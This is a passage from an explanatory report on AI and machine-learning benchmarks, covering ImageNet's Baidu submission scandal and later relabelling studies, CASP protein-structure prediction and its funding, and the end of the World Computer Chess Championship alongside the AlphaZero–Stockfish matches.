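|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 35 | 28.2% |
| 2011 | 15 | 25.8% |
| 2012 | 29 | 16.4% |
| 2013 | 81 | 11.7% |
| 2014 | 123 | 6.7% |
| 2015 | 157 | 3.6% |
| 2016 | 172 | 3.0% |
| 2017 | 115 | 2.25% |

The entry counts and the results since 2015 come from Park, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge (ILSVRC) 2017*. The organisers changed some categories in 2011 and 2012, so the first two rows are only roughly comparable with the rest. The University of Toronto's neural network, now known as AlexNet, won in 2012, and the runner-up had an error of 26.2%. In 2014 almost every team entered a network of the same general type.

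### Baidu's extra submissions

Researchers could also use the test server between the yearly rounds, with a limit of two submissions a week. Between 28 November 2014 and 13 May 2015, a team from the Chinese search company Baidu used at least 30 accounts to make at least 200 submissions, when the limit allowed fewer than 50. The team made more than 40 of its submissions in five days in March.

Wu (2015) and his colleagues at Baidu reported a top-5 error of 4.58%, lower than the 5.1% that Li and Deng (2017) give for a human in *Where have we been?*. This claim of beating humans rested on one person's score, because the 5.1% came from Andrej Karpathy, one of the contest's contributors, who had labelled test images himself to see how he compared with the machines.

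The organisers gave two slightly different descriptions of how they learned of the breach. On 19 May 2015 ImageNet (2015) announced, without naming Baidu, that someone had brought the matter to its attention. On 2 June it named the company and wrote that the organisers had noticed irregularities on 14 May. Both descriptions may be true, but the organisers did not explain in either how they had linked the user accounts to one team.

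The organisers contacted the team behind the paper on 17 May. Five days later, after consulting senior researchers, they told the team that its results were not directly comparable with other people's, and asked it not to submit to the server or the contest for 12 months. They worded this as a request, but AIwire (2015) described the company as disqualified.

The team apologised for what it called a mistake. Baidu investigated and concluded that a team leader had directed junior engineers to exceed the limit, AIwire reported, and the company dismissed Ren Wu, who led the team. Wu vigorously denied cheating, according to EnterpriseTech's *Ex-Baidu Researcher Ren Wu Denies Wrongdoing*.

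### How repeated submissions leak a hidden test

Every score reveals a little about the hidden labels, even though Baidu's engineers never saw them. ImageNet's notice of 2 June described two ways to benefit from this. A team can submit many slightly different versions of a system and keep the best-scoring one, or use the test scores to decide which ideas to pursue next.

Some of the gain from picking the best version is luck. On 100,000 images, a system with a true error of 5% will typically score within about 0.07 percentage points of 5%. Among 200 unrelated systems with that same true error, the luckiest would score about 0.2 points better than its true error. Versions of the same system make many of the same mistakes, so the gain from luck would usually be smaller. Still, first and second place in 2017 were only 0.23 points apart.

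An entrant could also extract answers on purpose. Suppose a system rates two labels about equally likely for a group of similar pictures. The entrant submits one file with the first label for the whole group, then the same file with the second label instead. The file that scores better has the label that is right more often. With enough submissions, this raises the score without improving the system's ability to recognise images. The organisers did not accuse Baidu of doing this.

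Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, proposed protecting leaderboards by updating an entrant's published score only when a new submission beats that entrant's previous best by a set margin, so that small changes reveal nothing. This depends on knowing which submissions come from the same entrant. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that when one participant has *M* accounts in a contest with only two possible answers, keeping the leaderboard's error within *ε* takes a number of test items proportional to *M*/*ε*³, ignoring logarithmic factors. If the same held for ImageNet, the organisers would need 30 times as many test images to give the same guarantee against a team with 30 accounts as against a team with one.

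### Why the organisers stopped

ImageNet (2017) announced that its July 2017 workshop would mark the end of the competitions and focus on unanswered questions. In their closing talk, Li and Deng said they were handing the contest over to Kaggle, a website that hosts data science competitions, because "democratizing data is vital to democratizing AI". This doesn't explain why they stopped running the contest themselves.

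The contest most likely ended because there was little room left to improve. In the final year, the winning error rate was less than half of what Andrej Karpathy had scored when he labelled test images himself, and the annual improvement had shrunk to under one percentage point. Much of the closing talk was about harder problems, such as working out what the people in a picture are doing and why.

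Alex Berg, one of the contest's organisers, said in 2017 that they had tried to retire one of its tasks in 2014. He said that companies including Google and Facebook, then among the strongest developers, objected because they liked having a central benchmark.

Kaggle took over hosting the three remaining challenges, which were locating objects in photographs, detecting every object in a photograph, and detecting objects in video. ImageNet's competition page still offers an evaluation server for the hidden test, with a limit of two submissions a week, and the organisers updated the test set in October 2019. But the yearly round ended, along with its common deadline and the workshop where the winners explained their methods.

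### Laboratories mark their own work

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) note in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* that most papers developed and tested their models on the validation set, whose labels are public. This was more convenient than using the server, but it meant that laboratories scored their own models on images meant for tuning.

This habit began while the contest was still running, so the end of the contest can't have caused it. But the yearly round had tested models against hidden labels, and after 2017 researchers could publish without that check. A laboratory can also test models on the validation set thousands of times in private and then report the best result. Baidu's 200 submissions became public only because they went through a server run by someone else.

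The contest had also separated systems by their training data. In its last round, systems trained only on the contest's images competed in one track and all others in a second (ImageNet, 2017). A team from the National University of Singapore and the company Qihoo 360 entered both, with an error of 2.74% using the provided data and 2.71% using outside data, so anyone could see that the extra images had hardly helped it.

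Later papers could use far larger private collections. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) mentions a model trained on JFT-300M, Google's internal collection of about 300 million images. Outsiders can't train a rival method on that collection, so they can't compare methods directly, as fixed training data had allowed in the 1993 speech test. They also can't check for themselves whether the collection contains any of the test images.

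### A second test set made by the same recipe

By 2019 laboratories had been tuning models on the same images for most of a decade, and many people suspected that the scores had become inflated. To test this, Recht and colleagues made a new set of 10,000 images. They used Flickr, the main source of the original images, and took photographs uploaded at around the same time as the originals. Like the original team, they paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to pick out the pictures that showed a named object. Then they ran dozens of published models on both sets.

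Every model did worse on the new images, most of them by 11 to 14 percentage points. The best model's top-1 accuracy fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. Its top-5 accuracy fell from 96% to 90%, close to that of the contest's 2013 winner, so the drop equalled about five years of apparent progress.

The models ranked almost the same on the new images as on the original ones. ResNet-152, a well-known network from 2015, came 21st on both sets, and AlexNet came 64th on both. The model that had ranked first fell to third and the one that had ranked fourth rose to first, but their accuracy on the new images was the same to one decimal place.

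Recht and colleagues split the change in a model's error into three parts:

*L*(S) − *L*(S′) = [*L*(S) − *L*(D)] + [*L*(D) − *L*(D′)] + [*L*(D′) − *L*(S′)]

Here *L* is the error rate, S is the old test set, S′ is the new one, and D and D′ are the populations of images that the two sets represent. The difference *L*(S) − *L*(D) shows how much the model has benefited from tuning to the old test. *L*(D) − *L*(D′) shows whether the new images are harder in general. *L*(D′) − *L*(S′) comes from chance, which accounts for about one point on 10,000 images.

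If tuning were to blame, the newest models should have lost the most, because they came after the most years of trial and error on the old set. They lost slightly less. The results lie close to a line,

new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2,

with both accuracies in per cent, so each point gained on the old test came with slightly more than a point on the new one. This is good evidence against the worst fear about public test sets, although it can't exclude a penalty that affects all models equally, as Recht and colleagues acknowledge.

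The choice of images mattered much more. The researchers built three test sets from the same pool of photographs. The sets differed in how many workers had picked each image as an example of its category. The researchers also checked the labels by hand and removed mistakes.

| Average share of workers who picked the image | Average change in top-1 accuracy from the old test |
|---|---|
| 73% | −11.8 points |
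| 85% | −3.2 points |
| 93% | +2.1 points |

A decision that most readers of a paper would not notice therefore changed accuracy by about 14 points. That is roughly the gap between the weakest and strongest neural networks in the study, excluding AlexNet and similar models.

According to *Are we done with ImageNet?* (Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues, 2020), later researchers disputed the size of the original drop in accuracy, attributing it to a statistical bias that the replication had introduced by accident. If they are right, the models are less fragile than they first appeared, but a careful team following written instructions also failed to reproduce the difficulty of the original test, so an accuracy of 83% means little unless we know which images were used to measure it.

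### New labels for the old images

Beyer and colleagues kept the original validation images and replaced the labels. The original labellers had seen one proposed label at a time and only had to confirm that it fitted, so they could accept a label that would have seemed wrong beside the alternatives. One picture labelled "passenger car", for example, shows a school bus. ImageNet also has separate categories for "sunglass" and "sunglasses", which nobody can reliably tell apart.

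The team collected label suggestions from a set of models and kept the original label wherever all the models agreed with it. Five people judged each suggestion for the remaining 24,889 of the 50,000 images, and a statistical method combined their answers, allowing for how often each person made mistakes. An image could end up with several correct labels. The team discarded 3,163 images that were left with no label.

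It then compared models' scores on the old and new labels. Each extra point on the old labels went with about 0.86 points on the new ones among the weaker half of the models, but only 0.51 among the stronger half, so recent progress was about half as large as it looked.

The rest came from learning which of several correct labels ImageNet's labellers were likely to have chosen. Pictures of desktop computers, for example, usually also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk, and ImageNet has categories for all of these. A perfect model that didn't know the labellers' habits would have to choose among the correct answers at random, and would match the official label about 30% of the time. Noisy Student, one of the best models of 2020, matched it 71% of the time because it had learned those habits, which is of no use outside the benchmark.

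The researchers worked at Google Brain and DeepMind, and Google had built Noisy Student and other leading models in the comparison. Their finding is more credible than if it had come from a competitor, because it discounted their own employer's results.

This can be reconciled with the work of Recht and colleagues, who found no sign that progress was becoming less real. They followed the original labelling procedure as closely as they could, so a model that had learned the procedure's quirks would keep much of that advantage on their new images. The newest models they tested also dated from 2018. A second test made by the same procedure can reveal that models have memorised particular images, but it's a poor way to find faults in the procedure itself.

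Together, the two studies support using old ImageNet scores to rank similar models whose scores differ by more than a point or so. They give much less support to using the scores to predict how often a model will be right. This limitation matters more to a hospital or a carmaker, which needs to know how many mistakes to expect, than to a researcher choosing between two network designs.

### ImageNet scores in 2026

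Top-1 accuracy on ImageNet is still the most commonly reported result in visual recognition, and most papers still use the labels from 2012, according to *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026). For this study, seven trained annotators rechecked the whole validation set with suggestions from AI models. They found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong, a third of the images deserved more than one label, and 3.8% of the images showed nothing from any ImageNet category.

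The contest's organisers had found a far lower error rate of 0.3%, or five mistakes in the 1,500 test images they checked by hand. They checked a different part of the dataset, but they had labelled both parts in the same way. The likelier reason for the gap is that confirming a plausible label is much easier than deciding which of 1,000 labels fits best.

The new labels raise the accuracy of models trained specifically to classify images by up to 1.2 points, but raise that of multimodal language models, which handle both text and pictures, by 5 to 6 points. So the old labels seem to understate how well general models recognise objects compared with specialised ones, which casts doubt on rankings that include both. Some of the increase may be an artefact of the labelling, because the annotators saw suggestions from AI models, including multimodal ones during the final checks. Volkov and colleagues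 acknowledge that this may have influenced the annotators' decisions.

Beyer and colleagues released better ImageNet labels for free in 2020. Researchers presumably still use the old ones because scores on new labels can't be compared with a decade of published results. While the contest was running, its organisers could have switched everyone to better labels, as WMT's organisers did with better texts, but they kept the same classification labels for the last six rounds.

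## What happened to protein structure prediction when its leading entrant left and its public funding ran out?

The Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP), the main contest in protein structure prediction, is still running, although its most successful entrant did not enter in 2022 and its public grant ended in 2025. John Moult and Krzysztof Fidelis founded CASP in 1994, and it takes place every two years. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, which largely determines what the protein can do. Finding that shape in a laboratory can take months or years, so biologists have long wanted to compute it from the order of the amino acids.

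### Answers on loan from laboratories

Before CASP, researchers usually tested their methods on structures that were already published. Gilson, Eberhardt and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assessment of Pharmaceutical Protein–Ligand Pose and Affinity Predictions in CASP16* that even careful researchers risked steering their predictions towards the known answer. CASP's organisers instead ask laboratories for structures that are finished or nearly finished but not yet published. They post each protein's amino acid sequence, and entrants send back predicted positions for its atoms.

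According to CASP's *Questions and Answers*, automatic servers usually get 72 hours for each target, teams with human experts get two weeks, and a team may submit up to five structures. Laboratories that provide a structure must keep it out of papers, preprints and conference material until the predictions are in. In return, CASP invites them to co-author articles about the round. Laboratories supplied about 1,300 targets over the first sixteen rounds. Independent assessors compare the predictions with the measured structures without knowing which group made each one.

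This is strictly blind prediction, so no entrant can train on the answers by accident. *A strategic roadmap for an atomistic machine-learning ecosystem* (2026) notes, however, that a new structure may closely resemble an old one. An entrant can then do well by copying the old one.

### The score, and DeepMind's two wins

CASP's best-known score is GDT_TS, short for global distance test, total score. A program lays the predicted chain over the measured one and works out how many amino acids it can bring close to their correct positions. If *P*ₙ is the percentage within *n* ångströms, then

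GDT_TS = (*P*₁ + *P*₂ + *P*₄ + *P*₈) / 4.

An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, and neighbouring carbon atoms in a protein are about 1.5 ångströms apart. A prediction that places 40% of the amino acids within one ångström, 60% within two, 80% within four and all of them within eight scores 70, the average of the four percentages. The loose thresholds give credit for a roughly correct overall shape, and the tight ones for precision. The score covers only the chain's backbone, so a high value doesn't guarantee that the side groups, where a drug often binds, are in the right place.

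Google's AI company DeepMind first entered CASP in 2018. Its system AlphaFold produced good models for 24 of the 43 hardest protein segments, which had no known relative to use as a guide. The next best group did so for 14. In 2020 AlphaFold 2 had a median GDT_TS of 92.4 across all targets. The Decoder reports that it matched the accuracy of experiments on 70 of nearly 100 sequences. CASP's organisers concluded that AlphaFold 2 had largely solved the problem for single proteins.

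Biologists accepted this quickly, even though nobody outside DeepMind could yet run AlphaFold 2 or read its code. They didn't need to, because DeepMind had submitted atom positions for structures it could not have seen, and other people had checked them.

### The 2022 round without DeepMind

DeepMind published AlphaFold 2's code in 2021 and did not enter the 2022 round, but most groups that did used AlphaFold in some form. The largest gains that year were on complexes, in which several protein chains fit together. *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2026), the organisers' overview of the 2024 round, attributes those gains directly to AlphaFold's methods.

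Some groups got better predictions from AlphaFold than its standard settings produced. Björn Wallner's group was the most successful on antibodies bound to their targets. It ran the program many times with different random starting points and altered inputs, and occasionally switched off parts of the network, to produce a wide variety of structures to choose from.

DeepMind's absence did the field little harm in 2022, because outsiders could run its system themselves and try to improve on it. But they could not find out whether DeepMind had since built something better.

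### How AlphaFold 3 took part in 2024

In May 2024, DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs published AlphaFold 3 in *Nature* without its code. It could model DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs, as well as proteins. Researchers could use it only through a website that at first allowed ten predictions a day and did not accept new drug-like molecules. Roland Dunbrack, who reviewed the paper, had repeatedly asked for the code and not received it.

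In an open letter, *AlphaFold3 Transparency and Reproducibility* (2024), scientists objected that the AlphaFold3 paper's level of disclosure was "appropriate for an announcement on a company website" but too low for a scientific paper, because others could neither reproduce the results nor build on them. That November, after CASP's 2024 prediction season had ended, DeepMind released the code for non-commercial use and offered the trained model to academics on request.

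That round still included AlphaFold 3. The Swedish bioinformatician Arne Elofsson ran the targets through its public website and supplied the results, and the organisers used AlphaFold 3 as a control in the category for drug-like molecules. WMT's organisers similarly collected translations from Gemini.

Kryshtafovych and colleagues found AlphaFold 3 modestly better than AlphaFold 2. An automatic entry called Yang-Server did slightly better than AlphaFold 3 on both single proteins and complexes, helped by careful preparation of the input data. On drug-like molecules, AlphaFold 3 comfortably beat every group that entered, so without it as a control, the published results would have understated what was possible.

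The website's results are probably worse than DeepMind itself could have achieved. Several groups gained accuracy by running AlphaFold thousands of times and choosing well among the predictions, and DeepMind had the expertise and computers to do the same. An outsider's test of a public version is useful for showing that a system is at least this good, but it doesn't show how well its maker would have done.

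With nearly every group using AlphaFold, it became harder to tell why one entry beat another. AlphaFold and similar programs start from an alignment, a list of similar sequences from related organisms, and in 2022 the best groups had stood out from the rest by the quality of their alignments. *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes an extra category, introduced in 2024, in which every group had to use the same alignments, so that alignment quality could not explain the differences between their results. DARPA's speech tests had supplied a common language model in 1993 for the same reason.

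### Where progress flattened

In the 2024 round, 110 research groups from 22 countries submitted more than 128,000 predictions. They made much less progress than entrants in either of the previous two rounds.

| Task | Result in 2024 |
|---|---|
| Single proteins | Almost no gain since 2022 |
| Protein complexes | A small gain, possibly because the targets were easier |
| Antibodies and similar proteins bound to their targets | The best group did poorly on three of eight |
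| Position of a drug-like molecule | AlphaFold 3's median error was just over 1 ångström, with many large misses |
| Strength of a drug's binding | A rank correlation of only 0.42 with the measurements |
| RNA | Poor without a related known structure, and deep learning no better than older methods |
| Proteins with several shapes | One accurate prediction of a previously unknown shape in ten targets |

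For single proteins, the flat scores are mostly good news. *CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the entrants did not miss the overall fold of any target. Kryshtafovych and colleagues think most predictions are now about as close to the measured structure as errors in the measurement allow. For three targets, the predictions helped an assessor suggest improvements to the experimental structures. Switchboard reached a similar point when mistakes in the official transcripts began to limit the test. CASP's organisers could respond by giving more space to harder problems.

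RNA scores were flat because the methods don't work well yet. The organisers attribute this mainly to a lack of training data, since the public archive of molecular structures gained only 116 RNA-only entries in 2024. A blind round showed that deep learning had not solved RNA structure prediction, although developers had claimed it had solved this problem too.

The drug results depend a lot on the threshold. Computational chemists usually count a predicted position as a success if it is within 2.5 ångströms of the measured one. Kryshtafovych and colleagues doubt that this is accurate enough for a chemist deciding which compound to make next. They suggest one ångström, which about half of AlphaFold 3's predictions met. Predictions of how strongly the molecules bind were worse. A rank correlation of 0.42 (on Kendall's measure, ignoring ties) means that about 71% of pairs were in the right order,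 compared with 50% for guessing. Giving the entrants the measured structures did not improve these predictions.

These were also fairly easy cases. The 228 unpublished complexes that the drug companies Roche and Idorsia had lent came from projects to refine compounds against well-known proteins, and many closely resembled complexes in the public archive. Other research has found that accuracy drops sharply on new kinds of complex. Still, it was useful that CASP obtained this material. A separate challenge series, D3R, used to test predictions of drug binding, but it is no longer active, and CASP has taken over part of its work.

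### The grant runs out

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) funded CASP from 1994 to 2025. NIH's *Center for Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP)* (2021) lists an award of $638,990 for fiscal year 2021, and the grant's 2023 record lists the same amount. NIH's *Prospective analysis to determine model accuracy performance and boundaries* (2022) lists a supplement of $297,890 for work on the limits of accuracy after AlphaFold 2.

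The money went to a small centre at the University of California, Davis. Its staff find targets, check and store the predictions, compute the scores and coordinate the assessors. Laboratories share the structures, and the entrants pay for their own computing. CASP cost about $1.3 million for each two-year cycle, which was cheap for a test that could settle whether a central problem in biology had been solved.

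CASP was short of money before its grant ended. On the page for its 2024 conference, it mentioned an "extremely tight funding situation", dropped its travel fellowships for outstanding entrants and asked institutions for financial support. The grant ended on 31 May 2025. Emergency support kept the centre open, but the support was due to run out in August, about eight months before the next round was supposed to start.

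Google DeepMind then helped with a donation that solved the immediate problem, but a one-time gift doesn't let a centre promise its staff jobs for the next round. CASP's website still named an NIH institute as its sponsor during the 2026 round. This is weak evidence that the grant had come back, since the line at the foot of the page could easily be left over from earlier years. *AI for scientific discovery is a social problem* gives CASP much of the credit for making AlphaFold possible, and takes the funding trouble as a sign of how fragile such shared projects are when government support wavers.

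### A past winner pays for the test

DeepMind has won CASP twice, and most entrants now build on its software. John Jumper, who led the AlphaFold 2 team, sits on CASP's scientific advisory board. A company in that position would benefit if the contest made its systems look good, and it could do the contest some damage by withdrawing its support. AI companies that pay their own evaluators create a similar conflict of interest.

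The scoring is well protected. Under the 2026 timetable, laboratories had until 1 September to submit their measured structures, one day after the prediction season was due to end, so for many targets even the organisers may not have had the answer while entrants were working. Assessors can't compete in the category they judge. CASP publishes all the predictions along with the scores, so anyone who distrusts the official ranking can compute another. The advisory board also includes David Baker and other scientists who run rival laboratories.

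A donor could influence the choice of tasks more easily than tamper with the scores. The organisers decide which categories to include, and the assessors may add new measures of accuracy, although they also apply the old ones where possible. A round that concentrated on single proteins would make AlphaFold look better.

In 2026, the CASP organisers told laboratories that a structure AlphaFold 3 could already model well was probably too easy, and that they wanted the ones it struggled with. This is reassuring about the donor's influence, but it biases the results against AlphaFold 3. The model will look worse on targets chosen for its failures than on ordinary proteins, and a rival with different weaknesses will look better by comparison. The 2026 scores are therefore a poor guide to how well AlphaFold 3 works in everyday use, and it would be unfair to rank it by them.

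None of these rules covers the possibility that the organisers will need DeepMind's money again. If they do, they might hesitate to drop a category in which DeepMind does well, or to publish a harsh assessment. There is no sign that this has happened. The 2024 overview was frank about AlphaFold's failures, but it went to the journal in October 2025 and credits only the NIH grant, so what the organisers write about the 2026 competition will be a better test.

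### The seventeenth round

CASP (2026) planned the round around problems that deep learning had not solved, including antibodies, drug-like molecules, RNA and proteins with more than one shape. For complexes, entrants first predicted the structure without being told how many copies of each chain were present, as a biologist often must, and then tried again with that information.

The loss of the grant does not seem to have driven entrants away. CASP's count from partway through the season shows 269 registered groups, 186 of which had already submitted a total of 25,945 predictions. The count seems to treat each method as a separate group. Counted that way, the whole 2024 round had 200 groups. CASP's totals don't show which groups are companies.

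The prediction season was over by 11 September. The numerical results were due online on 29 November, the day before the conference opened in Rome. The first report of winners came from Xinhua, China's state news agency. In *我国科研团队夺得蛋白质结构预测国际赛事多项第一*, Mao and Yang (2026) write that a joint team from Nankai University and the National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin took several first places, including those for single proteins, protein complexes, antibody-type complexes and estimating the accuracy of predictions.

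The team's system, EnsembleFold, runs several prediction programs and selects among their results. This approach fits the 2024 results, in which at least one group usually found a good position for a drug-like molecule but no single method did so reliably. Kryshtafovych and colleagues had suggested that running several methods would help if researchers could tell which answer to trust.

The information came from the supercomputer centre, which had reason to mention its victories but not its defeats. The story also gives ranks without accuracy scores. A team can rank first on antibodies and still get many of them wrong, so these results don't show whether the plateau of 2024 has ended. The assessors' papers should show that, but the papers on the 2024 round took about a year to appear.

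### What outsiders can check about commercial systems

In February 2026 Isomorphic Labs announced a drug design system called IsoDDE and reported that it more than doubled AlphaFold 3's accuracy on a difficult set of proteins bound to drug-like molecules. Predicting how such molecules bind to proteins is one of the areas where CASP had found the most room for improvement. Isomorphic did not release the system, so other researchers can't run it on new proteins or check how much its training data resembled the test.

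A small competitor has since claimed to have beaten IsoDDE. Xinzhiyuan's *10年太慢！顾全全团队叫板Dario* (2026), an enthusiastic Chinese article, reports that Geodesic Intelligence, a five-month-old start-up with a staff of 15, released NovaAtom-Lite on 10 November, and that the system overtook IsoDDE on FoldBench, a public benchmark outside CASP. Geodesic couldn't run IsoDDE itself, so it presumably compared its results with figures Isomorphic had published. If so, both companies reported their own scores, and neither had to commit to its answers before the correct ones were known.

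If Isomorphic published its predicted structures, outsiders could recompute the scores, but they couldn't tell how many versions the company had tried or whether it had adjusted the system after seeing the answers. CASP could remove most of that doubt without access to the code. Entrants must submit their predictions and a short description of their method, as DeepMind did in 2018 and 2020 while its software was still private. Isomorphic's total funding is $2.7 billion, according to the article, so the cost of entering is unlikely to be an obstacle.

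Old CASP targets are a poor substitute for new ones, as recent tests of general AI models show. In *Frontier models fold proteins with recall, not reasoning*, Ouyang mentions a benchmark on which frontier models, in the same situation as entrants in early CASP rounds, beat the best automatic methods of that time. But the answers have been public for decades, and recent models have trained on large amounts of biological data, so a model may remember a structure or a close relative of it.

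*Dream-Folding-Bench* (Zheng et al., 2026) tested AI agents that write and run their own code. The agents predicted structures reasonably well when they could search databases of sequences and known structures, but much less well without them. They were also barely better than chance at choosing the best of their own attempts. AlphaFold 2 is good at this. In a 2024 CASP test with about 8,000 predictions per protein, the one it was most confident in was typically only about 0.02 less accurate than the best, on a scale from 0 to 1.

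## Why did computer chess lose little when its world championship ended?

The World Computer Chess Championship ended in October 2024 after 50 years, but it was still easy to find out which chess program was strongest. Most of the best programs had stopped entering long before, and anyone could download them and play them against each other. Outsiders could not check a 2017 claim by DeepMind, the company behind AlphaFold, because it concerned a program DeepMind never released.

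### From Stockholm to Santiago de Compostela

The Soviet program Kaissa won the first championship, in Stockholm in 1974, with moves sent from Moscow. A volunteer body now called the International Computer Games Association (ICGA) later ran the event, at first every three years and then almost every year. Each team needed an operator in the hall to move the pieces on a real board, but its computer could be anywhere and of any size.

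Teams competed partly on hardware. *The 2022 World Computer Chess Championships*, the ICGA's report on that year's event, describes how winners moved from mainframes to supercomputers and then to purpose-built chips. IBM's Deep Blue, which used about 500 such chips, beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in a separate match in 1997. Academics then largely left the field to hobbyists and small companies. The championship had 30 entrants in 1999, nine in 2008 and four in 2017, according to a table by the ICGA's president, Schaeffer, in *CHESS*.

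Stockfish, a free program written by volunteers and one of the strongest in the world, was the most notable program missing from the championship. Entrants had to pay for travel, and a serious team also needed fast hardware and a good opening book, a file of prepared first moves. The rules also required a program to be the original work of the people entering it, which was awkward for a project with many contributors.

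In 2017 the ICGA tried to win the strongest programs back. Past contestants had complained about the cost and about returning to the same city every year (Levy, 2017, *Important announcement*). Levy, then the ICGA's president, dropped the entry fee, limited the field to four and offered each team 1,000 euros for expenses. The ICGA had already offered ten travel subsidies of the same amount in 2010 (*Rules for the 18th World Computer-Chess Championship*). Four programs came, but Stockfish was not among them. Mark Lefler, who co-wrote Komodo, the winning program, had written on a forum as mjlef that he would love Stockfish to compete and had never really understood why it didn't.

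The last championship, in Santiago de Compostela, Spain, had Google DeepMind as its sponsor and offered prize money and travel subsidies. Nine programs entered. Schaeffer (2024), in *2024 world computer chess championships*, had promised that most of the world's strongest programs would compete, but neither Stockfish nor Leela Chess Zero, the finalists in that year's main online tournaments, took part. ShashChess, a program derived from Stockfish, entered without the Stockfish team's endorsement.

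The organisers, the ICGA, had announced beforehand that it was "time to declare success", as quoted in Chessprogramming wiki's *World Computer Chess Championship*. Programs had improved from the level of a club player to one no human could match. The ICGA added that making them stronger had "no real research value" and that most games between them ended in draws. These are good reasons to end a research challenge whose goal was to beat people, but they don't explain why the best programs had been absent for years. Declaring success was also a graceful way to end an event that no longer decided which program was best.

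### What eight games can measure

An Elo rating is a number that summarises a player's strength, calculated from results against other rated players. If one player's rating is *d* points higher than another's, its expected share of the points, counting a draw as half, is

1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)),

which is 64% for a lead of 100 points and 55% for a lead of 35.

Suppose two programs are 35 rating points apart and draw 70% of their games. The stronger one should score 55% on average, which means winning 20% of the games and losing 10%. In an eight-game match, it would win only 58% of the time, tie 23% of the time and lose 19% of the time. It would take about 110 games to distinguish a 55% score from luck at the usual 95% confidence level. If the programs were ten points apart, it would take roughly 1,400 games to detect the difference.

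In the 2024 championship, each program played eight opponents once each, which makes it even harder to separate two close rivals. Stoofvlees, Jonny and Raptor shared the title with 5½ points each. In the ICGA's results, none of the top five programs lost a game, so all ten games between them must have been draws. Their final order depended only on how many of the four lower-placed programs each had beaten.

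One forum member had offered to bet $1,000 that Stockfish would win an eight-game tournament against this field. *ICGA WCCC and WCSC in Santiago de Compostela* (Pascutto, 2024) gives the results of a companion event on identical computers, in which ShashChess, a Stockfish derivative, finished half a point behind the winner. It came sixth in the main event. ShashChess isn't quite Stockfish, but we can learn very little from these results about how strong it is.

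Upsets were part of the event's appeal. People still talk about the 1995 game in which a prototype of Deep Blue lost to Fritz, running on an ordinary 90 MHz PC. By 2022, draws had made upsets rare. That year the three best programs drew every game with one another, and the title was decided by an "Armageddon" game, in which White gets twice as much time but Black wins if the game is drawn.

### The tournaments that had already taken over

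Volunteers had meanwhile been running downloadable programs against each other at home, over thousands of games, and publishing rating lists. The Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC), which began in 2010, also broadcasts games online around the clock. Its organisers choose the participants and run them on their own computers, so the programmers don't have to travel. Each main season ends with a 100-game match between the top two.

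TCEC is run by its organisers, and it has dealt with draws better than the old championship did. The organisers choose the opening positions and have learned to pick ones that give one side an advantage. Draws fell from 81 of 100 games in the final that ended in February 2019 to 36 of 100 in the one that ended in April 2026. Stockfish won the 2026 final by 41 games to 23 against Reckless, a newcomer to the final, so the public could still see a new rival emerge after the world championship had ended. The lopsided openings slightly change what the match measures, because a program can be better at exploiting or defending them without being as much better from the normal starting position.

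The ICGA could not easily copy this format. Its championship was meant to find the best combination of program, hardware and opening book. *The future of computer chess tournaments*, a report on the 2023 event, explains that participants were reluctant to give up their books. They agreed to play more games at a faster pace and to use set openings only for tie-breaks.

Since the championship ended, nobody regularly tests how well chess programs use very large machines. In 2023 Jonny ran on 100 processors with 32 cores each, and no online tournament provides a machine like that. Pascutto, who wrote Stoofvlees, pointed out that TCEC would never show Jonny or GridChess, another program built for a group of computers. The loss matters to a few specialists, but most people want to know which program is best on a computer they could own or rent.

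### A match behind closed doors

In December 2017 DeepMind announced that its program AlphaZero had beaten Stockfish. AlphaZero started with only the rules of chess and trained a neural network on 44 million games against itself, which took nine hours on thousands of specialised chips. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports that AlphaZero won 28 games of a 100-game match, drew 72 and lost none. This score of 64% is equivalent to a lead of 100 Elo points.

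DeepMind had chosen the opponent's version, hardware and settings. Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original authors, objected to nearly all of them in a statement that Doggers, in *AlphaZero Chess*, published in full:

- Each program had exactly one minute per move, so Stockfish could not save time for difficult positions, a skill its developers had worked hard on.
- The version of Stockfish was a year old.
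- It ran 64 parallel searches, far more than anyone had properly tested.
- Its hash table, the memory in which it stores positions it has already analysed, was much too small at one gigabyte.

Romstad objected to the match as a measurement, calling it a comparison of "apples to orangutans" because AlphaZero ran on custom chips that nobody could buy. But he thought AlphaZero could have played better with more work, and he found the arrival of a completely different kind of chess program exciting.

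Silver and colleagues wrote that they had chosen their settings to match tournament conditions, but their time limit didn't match that of the world championship five months earlier. Each program there had an hour and 45 minutes for the whole game plus 15 seconds per move, according to the official report, *WCCC 2017*, by Krabbenbos, van den Herik and Haworth.

Outsiders could investigate some of these objections because they had Stockfish. In the forum thread *AlphaZero Chess is not that strong*, hgm questioned the method, and another member estimated that a small hash table lowered Stockfish's strength by about 11 Elo points at a fixed search depth and made it about 20% slower to reach that depth. If that is roughly right, the small hash table alone can't explain a 100-point lead. But outsiders couldn't rerun the match with better settings, because only DeepMind had AlphaZero.

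### The 1,000-game rematch

DeepMind answered most of the objections a year later. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, by Silver, Hubert and colleagues, describes a 1,000-game match between AlphaZero and Stockfish, with three hours per player plus 15 seconds a move. Stockfish ran on 44 processor cores, as it had in TCEC. AlphaZero won 155 games, lost six and drew the rest.

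| | 2017 match | 2018 match |
|---|---|---|
| Games | 100 | 1,000 |
| AlphaZero's score | 64% | 57.5% |
| Draws | 72% | 84% |
| Equivalent Elo lead | 100 points | 52 points |

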